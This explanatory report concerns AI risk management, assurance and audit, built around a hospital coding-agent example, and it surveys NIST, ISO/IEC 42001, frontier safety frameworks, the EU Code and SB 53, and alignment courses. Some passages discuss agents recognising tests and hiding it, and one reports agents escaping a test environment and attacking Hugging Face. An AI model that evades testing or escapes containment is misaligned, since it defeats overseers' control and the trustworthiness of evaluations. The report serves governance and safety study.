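A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the upper bound to about 0.16% and the residual risk to 1.6 harmful changes a year, so the hospital would miss the criterion again.

### When the reviewer and the agent miss the same faults

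All three sums assume that reviewers catch the agent's faults as reliably as they caught the faults in their own test. As in the fault tree, a deadline can affect the agent and the reviewer on the same day. They can also share a misunderstanding. If both think that any two bookings in one week are duplicates, the reviewer will approve a change that cancels scans.

Suppose 30 of the 100 harmful changes are of this kind. The reviewers miss all 30, plus one in ten of the other 70, so 37 go live instead of 10. If the reviewers improve enough to catch 99% of ordinary faults, about 31 still go live, so the hospital has paid for a better review that stops only about six more harmful changes.

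More trials help somewhat. If the agent makes only ten harmful changes a year and the same share come from misunderstandings, three or four still go live, which is too many. But if the clerk who marks the trials shares the misunderstanding, the team could record 3,000 clean trials even though the agent cancels scans. A reviewer who asks another copy of the same model to check the code may have a similar problem.

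The hospital needs a safeguard that fails for different reasons, such as a nightly search for urgent referrals without an appointment, which doesn't depend on how anyone defines a duplicate. To bring 37 down to one, the search would have to find 36 before a patient missed an appointment. The board would also have to restate its criterion in terms of missed appointments, because the search finds a harmful change only after the change has gone live.

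### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers many of the same topics in its AI Risk Management Framework, which has four functions. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes the first, Govern, as applying throughout the other three. Under Govern, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and the organisation documents everyone's roles. At the hospital, the chief executive would approve a policy that names the medical director as the risk owner.

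Under Map, people describe what the system is for, where they will use it, whom it could affect and how much risk the organisation tolerates. They should then know enough to make a first decision about whether to use AI at all. The medical director could make that decision and sign the description.

Measure covers testing. NIST wants evidence that the residual risk stays within the organisation's tolerance, and assessment help from people who did not build the system. It also asks for a record of the risks nobody can measure, which a team could easily leave out of a report full of test results. The head of testing would choose the measures and sign the report. Under Manage, the organisation uses the results to monitor and respond to risks. The medical director would decide what to fix first and when to switch the agent off, and the records would be a risk treatment plan and a log of what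 people did.

Organisations may choose which parts of the framework to apply, and NIST does not intend the functions as a checklist or a fixed sequence. This makes the framework easy to adapt, but a hospital could claim to use it after doing only the easy parts. NIST is revising this version.

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, makes it harder to be so selective because it sets requirements that an auditor can check. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on*, a guide to the standard, lists the documents an organisation should expect to keep. They include an AI policy, a risk assessment and treatment plan, impact assessments, logs, and records of staff competence. Another is a statement of applicability, in which the organisation explains which controls it has chosen and which it has left out.

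It also adds a routine for checking the procedure itself. Internal auditors check whether people follow the procedure, and senior managers review the results. iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, a catalogue entry for the European edition of 2026, also lists corrective action. If the agent went live before the board had signed the criterion, the hospital would have to find out how the release got past the medical director and change the procedure, as well as obtain the signature. A hospital that already has a management system for quality or information security can build on it, because ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same pattern as the standards for those systems, according to EVS, the Estonian standards body.

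Even a hospital with perfect records could have chosen a bad criterion. ISO 31000 and the NIST framework both let the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, so the board could have set the limit at ten harmful changes a year, or 100, and still followed every step.

### How AI developers' own frameworks differ

Twelve developers of the most advanced models had published their own frontier safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These tie safeguards to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could become much more dangerous. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself, for example, is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

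The hospital starts from the harm it will accept and works back to the safeguards it needs, whereas a developer with a capability threshold starts from what the model can do. That is a sensible starting point because a developer can test whether a model finds software vulnerabilities but can't count the attacks that future customers will make with it. However, the developer could put every promised safeguard in place without anyone knowing how much risk remains.

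In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose a way to combine the two. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a yearly probability of harm of a given severity. It then works out which test score indicates too much danger and how strong the safeguards must be at that score. In their fictional example, once a model scores 60% on a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must reach a specified level of security, chosen to keep the risk of about $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the developer can't reach that level, it stops development until it can.

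Any two of these quantities determine the third, as in the hospital's calculation. With a criterion of one and an agent that may make 100 harmful changes, the review has to catch 99%. If the review can catch only 90%, the agent must make no more than ten harmful changes. Campos and colleagues think developers are usually in the second case, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so they can mostly vary only the model's capability.

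Published frameworks fall well short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no acceptable probability for such harm. Seven companies had nothing on internal audit.

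The low scores are partly a result of how the assessors scored companies. The assessors work at SaferAI and marked companies against SaferAI's own framework, by Campos and colleagues. SaferAI also helped G42, which came third, write its framework. They scored companies' documents rather than their practices, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. But a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible demands alone can't explain the median.

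The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides more recent evidence, covering nine companies up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade the companies. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The other four had no framework. The reviewers found that thresholds were still rarely quantitative. They also criticised how companies make decisions, noting that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. These grades depend mostly on public documents too, and on how each reviewer weighed them.

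The biggest change is to Anthropic's commitment to pause. Stelling and colleagues credited the company with committing to pause training of more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. The Future of Life Institute reports that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The 34% score therefore probably applies to an older, firmer version of the policy. The institute says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their commitments.

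If companies make a pause conditional on what their competitors do, they can all lower their standards without any of them breaking a promise. The argument for the condition is that the world may be no safer if one careful company stops while less careful ones continue, but every company can say this about the others. A hospital that expected ten harmful changes a year would still fail a criterion of one, even if another hospital expected 20.

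### Are the numbers only guesses?

A developer that puts the risk of its AI model helping to cause a pandemic at "less than 1% a year" is guessing, because nobody can count past cases the way the hospital can count harmful changes. ISO concedes that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a problem when the consequences are severe. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods struggle to connect test scores to real harm. They point to aviation, where the US regulator limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Aircraft engineers, however, have component tests and a very long record of ordinary flights.

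Small differences between guesses can also compound. Suppose a disaster requires five steps, and an expert gives each a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is about 0.03%. A second expert says 40% for each step and gets about 1%, more than 30 times as much. Whether the release meets a criterion of 0.1% then depends on which expert the company asked.

Campos and colleagues reply that a developer without a stated risk tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine it. Stelling and colleagues point out that writing the tolerance down also makes it visible if the developer later loosens it. Anyone can see a developer raise its limit from 1% to 5%, but outsiders may not notice if it promises safeguards against "meaningful uplift" to an attacker and gradually changes what it counts as "meaningful".

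This is a good defence of having a criterion, but a weaker defence of the estimate compared with it. A company under pressure could keep its limit at 0.1% and look for an expert who says 20%. To prevent this, people with no stake in the release should make the estimates and report a range. If the range includes the limit, the company hasn't shown that it meets the criterion.

A criterion doesn't always have to be a number. A company can clearly fail a rule such as "No release unless a named person can shut the system down within ten minutes." Google DeepMind attached no acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned models, saying they were exploratory. That is candid about the state of the science, but without criteria there is no test the company can fail.

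### What the skill consists of

An alignment graduate could learn the arithmetic in this example in an afternoon. It is harder to set a criterion before the results arrive, assign each risk to someone who can act on it, and escalate when the hospital misses the criterion.

Suppose the calculation comes back on Thursday with ten harmful changes a year, and the hospital has promised to launch on Monday. Someone suggests that a cancelled appointment shouldn't count as harmful if the patient gets a new one within a fortnight. Someone else thinks a limit of one was never realistic. Either of them may be right. ISO says organisations should review their criteria and amend them if necessary, so a competent risk manager can't refuse every change.

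The board can test a proposed change to the criterion by asking whether anyone would have suggested it if the results had been good. Restating the criterion as missed appointments passes this test, because the nightly search gives the board a reason to do so regardless of the trial results. Raising the limit to ten on Thursday afternoon fails, because nobody would have suggested it if the results had been good. In either case, the board should keep the old criterion on file and record why it changed.

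Assigning a risk owner means finding one person who can delay the launch and will have to explain the decision later. A committee is a poor choice, and so is a junior analyst whom managers can ignore. Campos and colleagues would also separate the owner from the senior executive who runs the risk process, so that someone without a launch deadline can challenge the owner's decision.

At the hospital, the risk manager reports the result to the medical director, who can postpone the launch. If she wants to go ahead anyway, she has to ask the board, because she can't waive a criterion the board set. The procedure should also specify what happens while everyone waits for an answer, and the safe choice is to keep the agent off.

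The same applies after the launch. Even if the hospital meets its criterion exactly, with an average of one harmful change a year, there is about a one in four chance of two or more in any given year. The board should therefore decide beforehand how many harmful changes in a year will lead it to switch the agent off, because once a second one has happened, someone can always put it down to bad luck.

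## Regulatory documents and audit evidence

The hospital's board has decided how many harmful changes in a year will lead it to switch the agent off. By the time the agent reaches that limit, the chair may have retired and the medical director may remember a different number. The decision is useful only if someone wrote it down in a form that a person who wasn't involved can check.

Regulatory documents serve the same purpose for duties that come from outside the organisation. A law or code sets out in general terms what a company must do, and someone at the company has to produce a record that others can use to check whether it did.

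### From a clause to a document

The company that supplies the coding agent has more detailed duties than the hospital. If it has signed the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), and its model is advanced enough for the safety and security chapter to apply, it must report certain information before putting the model on the market, including "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation".

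A compliance officer first identifies the clause's purpose, which is to let outsiders interpret the test results for themselves. She then splits the clause into requirements that the company could meet or miss separately, and looks for evidence of each.

| Requirement | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The report covers each relevant evaluation | A list of all 12 evaluations, with a reason for leaving any out | None |
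| It gives at least five samples from each | A count for each evaluation | The team kept only three outputs from one evaluation |
| The samples are random | The program that drew them, with its settings | An engineer chose the samples for two evaluations by hand |
| Each sample has an input and an output | The stored files | None |

These gaps would be easy to hide, since five well-chosen transcripts look much like five random ones. The officer records the gaps, names the engineer who will fix them and sets a deadline. The team has to rerun one evaluation because the missing outputs no longer exist.

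Then she has the head of evaluations sign the report for the accuracy of the results, and an executive sign for the decision to release the model. Under the Code, a report is "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require.

Some months later, the supplier wants to let the agent edit the patient database. The Code includes new access to tools among its examples of reasons to update the report. Because the supplier is making this change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and report before customers get the new version. The officer can use her table to find the evidence that applies only to the old version.

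### Framework, model report and incident report

The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its current text dates from July 2025, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin to enforce them. The safety and security chapter applies to companies that provide the most advanced models, so the hospital has no duties under it.

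A signatory's framework describes how the company manages risk across all its models. It must define measurable risk tiers, justify why they keep the risk acceptable, and allocate responsibility. At least once a year, the company must assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it. It must record every departure from the framework and the reason for it, and plan a remedy if more departures are likely. A lack of recorded departures does not prove that staff followed the framework, because the company may not have checked.

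In the model report, the company must justify in detail why a particular model's risks are acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case whose writer has to name some of the defeaters in advance. Loss of control over a model is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, so writing the report requires alignment knowledge. The EU's AI Office receives the report almost entirely unredacted, and generally receives an update every six months for a company's most capable models.

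Incident reports have short deadlines. Suppose the rule about duplicate bookings cancels a scan, and a patient's cancer goes untreated for months. The supplier has 15 days from learning that its model was involved to send an initial report. The limit is ten days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The initial report has to cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the supplier's response. A root cause analysis can follow in the updates, which are due every four weeks until the supplier has resolved the incident. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution.

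An alignment graduate could probably help explain why the model wrote the bad rule. But the chain of events also includes the Friday deadline and the help desk's failure to tell the reviewer about the missing scans. The supplier can't reconstruct these from its own records, and if the hospital keeps its logs for only a month, nobody can. The Code gives this as a reason to set up record keeping before anything goes wrong.

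Samwald and colleagues also say that a team testing a model should combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. Indicators of this are a PhD or recognised publications, having designed an established evaluation method, three years of relevant work, or equivalent research experience. Someone who has only taken a short alignment course would probably not qualify on these grounds, but could work alongside people who do.

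The company must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company searches for evaluators and can't find any. If it can't find any, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

### The framework California requires

The main duties in California's SB 53 are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A promise that was once voluntary therefore becomes a legal duty for as long as it stays in the framework. Fortune (2026) gives the threshold for large developers as $500 million in annual revenue.

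| | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | The public |
| Acceptable risk | Define measurable tiers and justify why the risk is acceptable | Describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Report on a new model | Full results and methods of relevant evaluations, with random samples | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
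| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Describe how the developer uses them, and state how far they were involved |
| Review of the framework | Every 12 months or sooner, with a log of changes | At least yearly; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to ten topics, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. A developer with a weak approach could comply by describing it accurately. The main difference under the Code is that the developer would also have to argue that its approach keeps the risk acceptable, although the regulator would still need to recognise a poor argument.

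California relies more on the public to check developers' claims. A system card can serve as the required report, so anyone can compare it with the framework. Developers may black out trade secrets and some other information, but must describe what they removed and keep the original for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

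The California Legislature (2025) enacted SB 53, which had not been amended as of May 2026. California has since enacted SB 813, a separate law on independent verification organisations, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. A company subject to both SB 53 and the Code may be able to meet many of their requirements with one framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the Code but also on SB 53.

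### One test result, recorded twice

The hospital's 300 trials without a reviewer also need a record. The table compares what a hurried team might write with what a reader who wasn't involved would need to know.

| | Weak record | Sound record |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | "Latest version" | Agent version 4.2, on copies of the hospital's referral and appointment programs taken on 2 March |
| Method | "Rigorous testing" | The agent made one requested change per trial. No reviewer took part. A clerk then checked that every urgent patient still had a valid appointment |
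| Sample | "Hundreds of changes" | 300 requests, drawn at random from last year's |
| Result | "Passed" | No harmful change. 95% upper bound: about 1% |
| Limitation | Left blank | The agent may have recognised the trials. The clerk may have missed some harm. Nobody has tested whether reviewers catch 90% of harmful changes |
| Decision | "Safe to launch" | Launch postponed. At 10,000 changes a year, up to ten harmful ones could go live, and the board's limit is one |
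| Responsible person | "AI team" | The head of testing signed the result. The medical director signed the decision on 12 March |

Nobody could use the weak record to find a mistake, even though nothing in it is exactly false except perhaps the decision. If the supplier releases version 4.3 in May, a reader can't tell whether "latest version" still applies. "Passed" also doesn't show that the same clean result is good enough for a limit of 100 harmful changes a year but not for a limit of one.

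The sound record took perhaps half an hour longer to write. Its most useful line may be the limitation about the reviewers, because the hospital can see from it what to test next. The head of testing also keeps the 300 requests, the agent's changes and the clerk's notes, since the record only summarizes them.

### What an auditor does with the records

Suppose the hospital improves its safeguards until it meets the board's limit, and launches the agent in April. In October, an auditor comes to examine how the hospital has managed the agent since the launch.

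The auditor starts with the criteria, the written requirements against which she'll judge the hospital. One comes from the hospital's own procedure, which requires the reviewer to approve any change to the booking rules before it goes live. She may think two reviewers would be better, but she can't fail the hospital for using one, because it never adopted a rule requiring two.

The agent has made about 1,000 changes to the booking rules since April, too many to read, so she checks a random sample. She draws it herself because the hospital would be tempted to offer its tidiest files. If 5% of the changes lacked prior approval, a sample of 25 would have more than a one in four chance of including none of them. With a sample of 60, the chance falls below 5%, using the same calculation as for the clean trials.

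An approval form shows only that someone filled it in. To corroborate it, the auditor compares the time on it with the server's log of when the change went live, then checks the staff rota to see whether the reviewer was working. She also asks the reviewer to open one of the changes and explain it. If the log shows 31 approvals in six minutes, it may be that nobody read the code, even if every form is complete.

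The auditor must also be independent of the people she examines. The Code defines an independent outside party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. Hospitals pay their auditors, so the definition can't sensibly rule out every fee. But a firm that gets most of its income from one client would struggle to meet it, and so would an auditor who had helped write the approval procedure.

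### Writing a finding of nonconformity

In her sample the auditor finds three changes that went live without approval. Her finding might read:

> The hospital's change procedure requires the reviewer to approve any change to the booking rules before it goes live. In a random sample of 60 changes made between April and September, three went live at 18:00 on Friday 12 June, but the reviewer did not approve them until Monday 15 June. These times match in the server log and the approval forms. The hospital did not follow its procedure for these three changes.

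The finding gives the requirement, the evidence and the mismatch between them, and the hospital can dispute any of these. Writing "Review controls are weak" would leave the hospital with nothing to check or correct, and writing "The reviewer was careless" would assert a cause the auditor hasn't established.

She also avoids writing that 5% of all changes went live without approval, because three out of 60 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%, and all three happened on the same evening. She should look at other evenings before a deadline and report those results separately, because she did not choose those evenings at random.

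The hospital first checks whether the three changes cancelled anyone's appointment. Then it looks for the cause and finds that a supplier update two days earlier had restored the agent's old setting, which treated silence as approval. The hospital could block unapproved changes with a rule on its own server, where the supplier's updates can't affect it. Reminding the reviewer to be careful would leave the cause in place.

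Sometimes the criterion itself is in doubt. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The watchdog had compared OpenAI's conduct with the company's own framework, which required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception, for models with high cybersecurity risk. The model had reached that level, but OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

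OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, though it called its own wording "ambiguous". In the safety report it released with the model, it said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. An auditor would ask for a dated document showing that staff read the clause this way before the release. Without one, she could not tell whether OpenAI had clarified the criterion or changed it to fit the result. She could still report the ambiguity as a fault, because nobody can reliably comply with a rule that has two reasonable readings.

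### Turning advice into a requirement

People who draft standards try to prevent this kind of dispute. In most standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks advice. An assessor has to be able to tell from evidence whether an organisation has met each requirement, and the committee has to agree on the wording.

An alignment researcher might recommend that "evaluators should consider whether the agent can recognise a test". This is good advice but a useless requirement, because anyone can claim to have considered it. "Evaluators shall ensure that the agent cannot recognise a test" is stricter, but nobody knows how to prove it. A third attempt works better: **the test report shall state in how many trials the agent's output referred to being tested, and shall give the results with and without those trials.**

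An assessor can check this against the stored outputs. It could also change a decision, because leaving out the trials in which the agent mentioned being tested could push the hospital's upper bound well above 1%.

The committee would still argue about it. A supplier might ask whether "these patients look invented" counts as a reference to being tested, so the draft needs to define the term and perhaps require two people to mark each output. A small firm may object to the cost and propose marking a random sample of 100 outputs. The alignment researcher could point out that an agent may recognise a test and not mention it. A developer could also train its model never to mention tests, which would lower the count without fixing the problem. The committee might therefore also require a list of the differences between the trials and real use, which the Code suggests as one way to show that test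 results apply outside the test.

Standards committees usually work by consensus, meaning that no important member maintains a serious objection. This favours vague wording, because members can all agree that testing should be "adequate" while each imagines a different amount of it, but they may object to a specific number.

The Code isn't a formal standard, but its drafts went through a similar process. According to The Decoder, the first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing" before release. The final text lists the qualifications evaluators need and gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search for evaluators. An assessor can check how long a call was open more easily than whether testing was "sufficient". But an evaluator's expertise still has to be "significant", and the AI Office will have to decide what that means.

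The Code does not score compliance numerically either. Its third draft left out key performance indicators and sharpened the reporting duties instead, according to the European Commission (2025). The Code therefore depends heavily on how well companies write their reports and how well officials read them.

### Do tidy documents make anyone safer?

Critics object that requiring documents and audit evidence rewards companies for producing good documents instead of safe systems. Staff can complete a form within a week, while a safeguard might take six months to build. The Nimrod inquiry found the same fault in a safety case, and some recent events at AI companies seem to support the objection.

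In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. The state alleges that the company assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In its complaint, the state calls the company's safety promises deceptive, the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports.

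The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also says it published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, and strengthened its safeguards.

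The state alleges that the public statements gave a false picture of the testing, which nobody can establish without internal records. The Midas Project's complaint also depended on documents. It could compare OpenAI's safety report with the company's framework only because both were public. That was one critic's complaint about one model, so it can't show how often companies depart from what they write.

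Outsiders can also hold a company to what its documents say. If a law punishes false statements, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to make vague ones, such as "We apply appropriate safeguards," which are hard to prove false. SB 53 does little to prevent this, because a developer can comply by describing its approach in general terms. The Code does more, because it requires measurable tiers and the random samples give officials evidence that the company didn't choose.

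However, someone has to read these documents. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and warned that its existing staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. They had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. If officials check only that every section has been filled in, companies will learn to write only what is needed to pass that check.

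The hospital also has to limit the time its reviewer spends on forms, because it leaves her less time to read the agent's code. On a Friday with 40 changes to check, losing an hour could let a harmful change through. The server can record the version, the time and the test results automatically. The reviewer then has to write only what the server can't record, such as why she approved a change that cancels appointments.

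## What alignment courses teach

A course can let students practice a skill before an employer trusts them to use it in a real hospital. The complaint's second premise is that alignment courses don't do this for the four skills on the critics' list. This seems right about safety cases but is too strong about hazard analysis, because one course explains several methods by name and others have students do something similar to hazard analysis. For risk management frameworks and regulatory documents, students mostly read what companies and governments have written.

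This section compares courses that introduce people to alignment or to the governance of advanced AI, and whose organisers or teachers published an account of topics and assignments in 2025 or 2026. The one exception is the older ML Safety Course, included as the best counterexample. These are prominent courses, not a random sample. Outlines also can't show everything that happens in a class, where a teacher may spend twenty minutes on safety cases because a student asked about them.

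### BlueDot Impact's technical course

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. Its *Technical AI Safety* course is free and online, and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. Students spend about half of that time reading and writing, and the rest discussing the material in groups of about eight. They study evaluations, interpretability, AI control and ways of training safer models.

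Most of this concerns the model, but the course outline in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* includes a 50-minute exercise called "Break the kill chain". A kill chain is the series of steps an attacker must complete, and students presumably look for a step where a safeguard would stop the attack. The readings in *Unit 5*, from the same part of the course, cover AI-enabled coups, pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure.

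A graduate could use the same idea on the hospital's appointment software. The agent writes a bad rule, the reviewer misses it, the program cancels a scan and nobody tells the patient. The hospital could add a safeguard at any of these steps. But someone who looked only for steps in the chain could overlook the release deadline. The exercise also takes up less than 3% of the course.

Students spend another hour on how an AI company tests for safety, choosing among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A participant's summary of the 2025 course, also called *Technical AI Safety*, mentions studying Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing risk, so some graduates have read such a framework. The outline has no exercise in applying one, which would involve, for example, telling a medical director days before a launch that it fails the board's criterion.

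BlueDot Impact tells applicants that the AI Security Institute and NIST are hiring people who understand the systems being regulated. It offers its course as a technical foundation for such work and does not claim to teach the work itself.

BlueDot Impact recommends that students first take its 25-hour course on AGI strategy, which covers the incentives and risks of AI development. The course's *Unit 4* is called "Defence in Depth", a safety engineering term for using several layers of safeguards in case one fails. The readings for one layer cover alignment, AI control and the protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Students learn the principle, but these readings apply it to the safeguards of the company that builds the model. The hospital would need different layers, such as the reviewer and the nightly search for missing appointments.

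### Reading groups and university classes

MIT AI Alignment, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs a shorter introduction called *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). It consists of eight weekly meetings with no work in between. Topics include outer alignment (whether the goal developers give a model is the goal they want), inner alignment (whether the model learns that goal or a different one), threat models and AI policy.

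MIT's *Week 7*, the reading list for the governance week, includes California's SB 53 and an analysis of the EU's AI Act. Members could learn from it what SB 53 requires of a developer, but they would not have gathered evidence that a developer met a requirement, as the compliance officer did with the random samples.

Other university teachers concentrate on measurement. Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) introduces a course on technical safety and explains that measuring safety can be difficult because people and AI components interact in complex ways. STPA is a method for analysing such interactions. A measurement course could use it to decide what to measure, though a course that discusses interactions doesn't necessarily teach STPA.

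In a tutorial from the University of Edinburgh's *Security, Privacy & Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), students compare how well companies' language models resist harmful prompts, then write simple filters for the prompts that got through. The tutorial is part of an AI ethics course, so someone who looked only at alignment courses would miss this practical work with safeguards. The students also discuss which model is most "safe". An assurance worker would want to know what the model was for before answering, since a model that refuses every request for help making a weapon could still wrongly cancel a patient's medical scan.

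### ARENA and MATS

ARENA trains people to do technical research and engineering in AI safety. Its eighth programme ran full time in London for five weeks in May and June 2026. After an optional week on neural networks, participants spent a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning, evaluations and a final project. ARENA received 571 applications, and 26 people finished. It selects partly for skill in Python programming, so it reaches fewer people than BlueDot Impact but can expect much more of them.

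The evaluations week includes threat modelling. *Designing evals*, an unofficial study guide, describes exercises in which learners write a threat model, a specification and about 20 test questions by hand. They later generate, score and filter about 300 questions. The guide suggests testing for power-seeking.

The exercise gives learners practice in turning a possible harm into a test. At the hospital, a graduate could start from "the agent might cancel an urgent scan" and design a trial in which a patient has two appointments in one week. The difficulty is knowing that such patients exist, which the hospital's analyst has to learn from a booking clerk. In the exercise, learners can just think about what a power-seeking model might do.

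ARENA participants also learn to use Inspect, the AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations. The skills listed in the Institute's job notices for researchers were mostly machine learning and programming, so ARENA prepares people fairly directly for that part of assurance work.

Some participants wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong or weak, including baselines and statistical significance. Someone who can build the hospital's trial but doesn't know what 300 clean results establish might tell the medical director that the agent is safe.

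When participants suggested new material, they most often asked for agentic coding, red teaming, scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI on work that people find hard to check) and more on AI control. The requests that ARENA reports don't include hazard analysis or safety cases. Participants may not need these methods for the research jobs they want, or may not know enough about them to ask.

MATS is harder to compare because it is a mentoring programme, so what fellows learn depends largely on their mentor and project. A fellow whose mentor works on safety cases may write one, while a fellow who studies a model's internal computations probably won't.

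### Governance without compliance

BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* course is about how governments and other institutions should shape the development of very capable AI. It lasts 40 hours, in six units, each with four to five hours of reading and exercises followed by a two-hour discussion. The organisers warn applicants that it is "not a course on corporate compliance or internal AI-use policies", so it does not make up for what the technical courses omit.

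The August 2026 course outline in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* includes material on system cards and the limits of companies' promises. Students write briefings, do a mapping exercise and consider how governance would work if AI progress accelerated. Later units cover disputed questions, such as whether to slow down frontier development. The course was shorter that summer, at 25 hours, so the organisers may have added exercises since.

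Writing a briefing is useful practice for regulatory work, because the writer has to explain evidence to someone who will act on it. But a briefing recommends what a minister or an executive should do, whereas a compliance record has to show what a company did, on which date and with whose approval. Someone good at briefings could still write "rigorous testing" under "method" without realising that an auditor couldn't use it.

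Standards used to be more prominent in BlueDot Impact's governance course. In 2023, Unit 4 was devoted to AI standards and regulations, with an hour and 40 minutes of reading. The newer outline has no unit with that title, though the subject could still come up in the unit on policy proposals.

Students in a Stanford AI governance class in autumn 2025 did a group policy assignment, and law students also wrote a research paper of at least 25 pages on a subject of their choice. A law student could have examined how a company should prove that it follows the EU's Code of Practice, but could have received the same mark for a paper on export controls.

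### The ML Safety Course

The Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Course is the main exception to the gap between alignment training and assurance work. Dan Hendrycks, who created the course, started with risk analysis and then covered the robustness, monitoring and alignment of machine-learning systems. He also taught failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which scores each way a part could fail, and three ways of thinking about accidents.

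A bow tie diagram puts an unwanted event in the middle. On the left are its possible causes and the barriers that might prevent the event, and on the right are its consequences and the barriers that might limit the damage. The Swiss cheese model represents safeguards as slices with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) explains accidents as failures of control and is the theory behind STPA.

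*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* is a review by an engineer from the oil and gas industry who had no work experience in machine learning. The reviewer watched the videos and looked through the review questions. They thought the course gave a great overview of accident models that engineers commonly use. It also impressed them with its explanation of why simple chains of cause and effect don't work for complex systems.

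The criticisms are more useful for judging whether students could apply this. The course treated risk as the product of the hazard (its probability and severity), people's exposure to it, and their vulnerability. For a wet floor, these would be the slippery surface, the number of people who walk across it, and how easily their bones break. It then connected alignment with reducing the hazard, monitoring with reducing exposure, and robustness with reducing vulnerability.

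The reviewer could not follow these connections. Exposure should mean that someone is in the way of a hazard, but monitoring exposes a hazard in the sense of revealing it. The reviewer preferred the usual formula, that risk is the probability of an event times the severity of its consequences. A student who learned the three-part version might have trouble explaining it to a hospital's risk manager.

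The reviewer also objected to the course's bow tie diagram, which put monitoring on the right, among the measures for recovery. The reviewer argued that a wet-floor alarm only helps people avoid falling and doesn't soften the fall. Thomas Woodside, who helped create parts of the course, answered that a detector could identify a situation too dangerous for an AI system and stop people from using the system there.

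Both could be right, depending on which event is in the middle of the diagram. If the hospital chooses "a harmful change goes live", the nightly search for missing appointments belongs on the right, because it limits the damage from a live change. If the event is "an urgent patient misses a scan", the same search belongs on the left. An analyst has to choose the event before drawing the barriers, and students would probably learn this faster by drawing their own bow tie than by looking at one.

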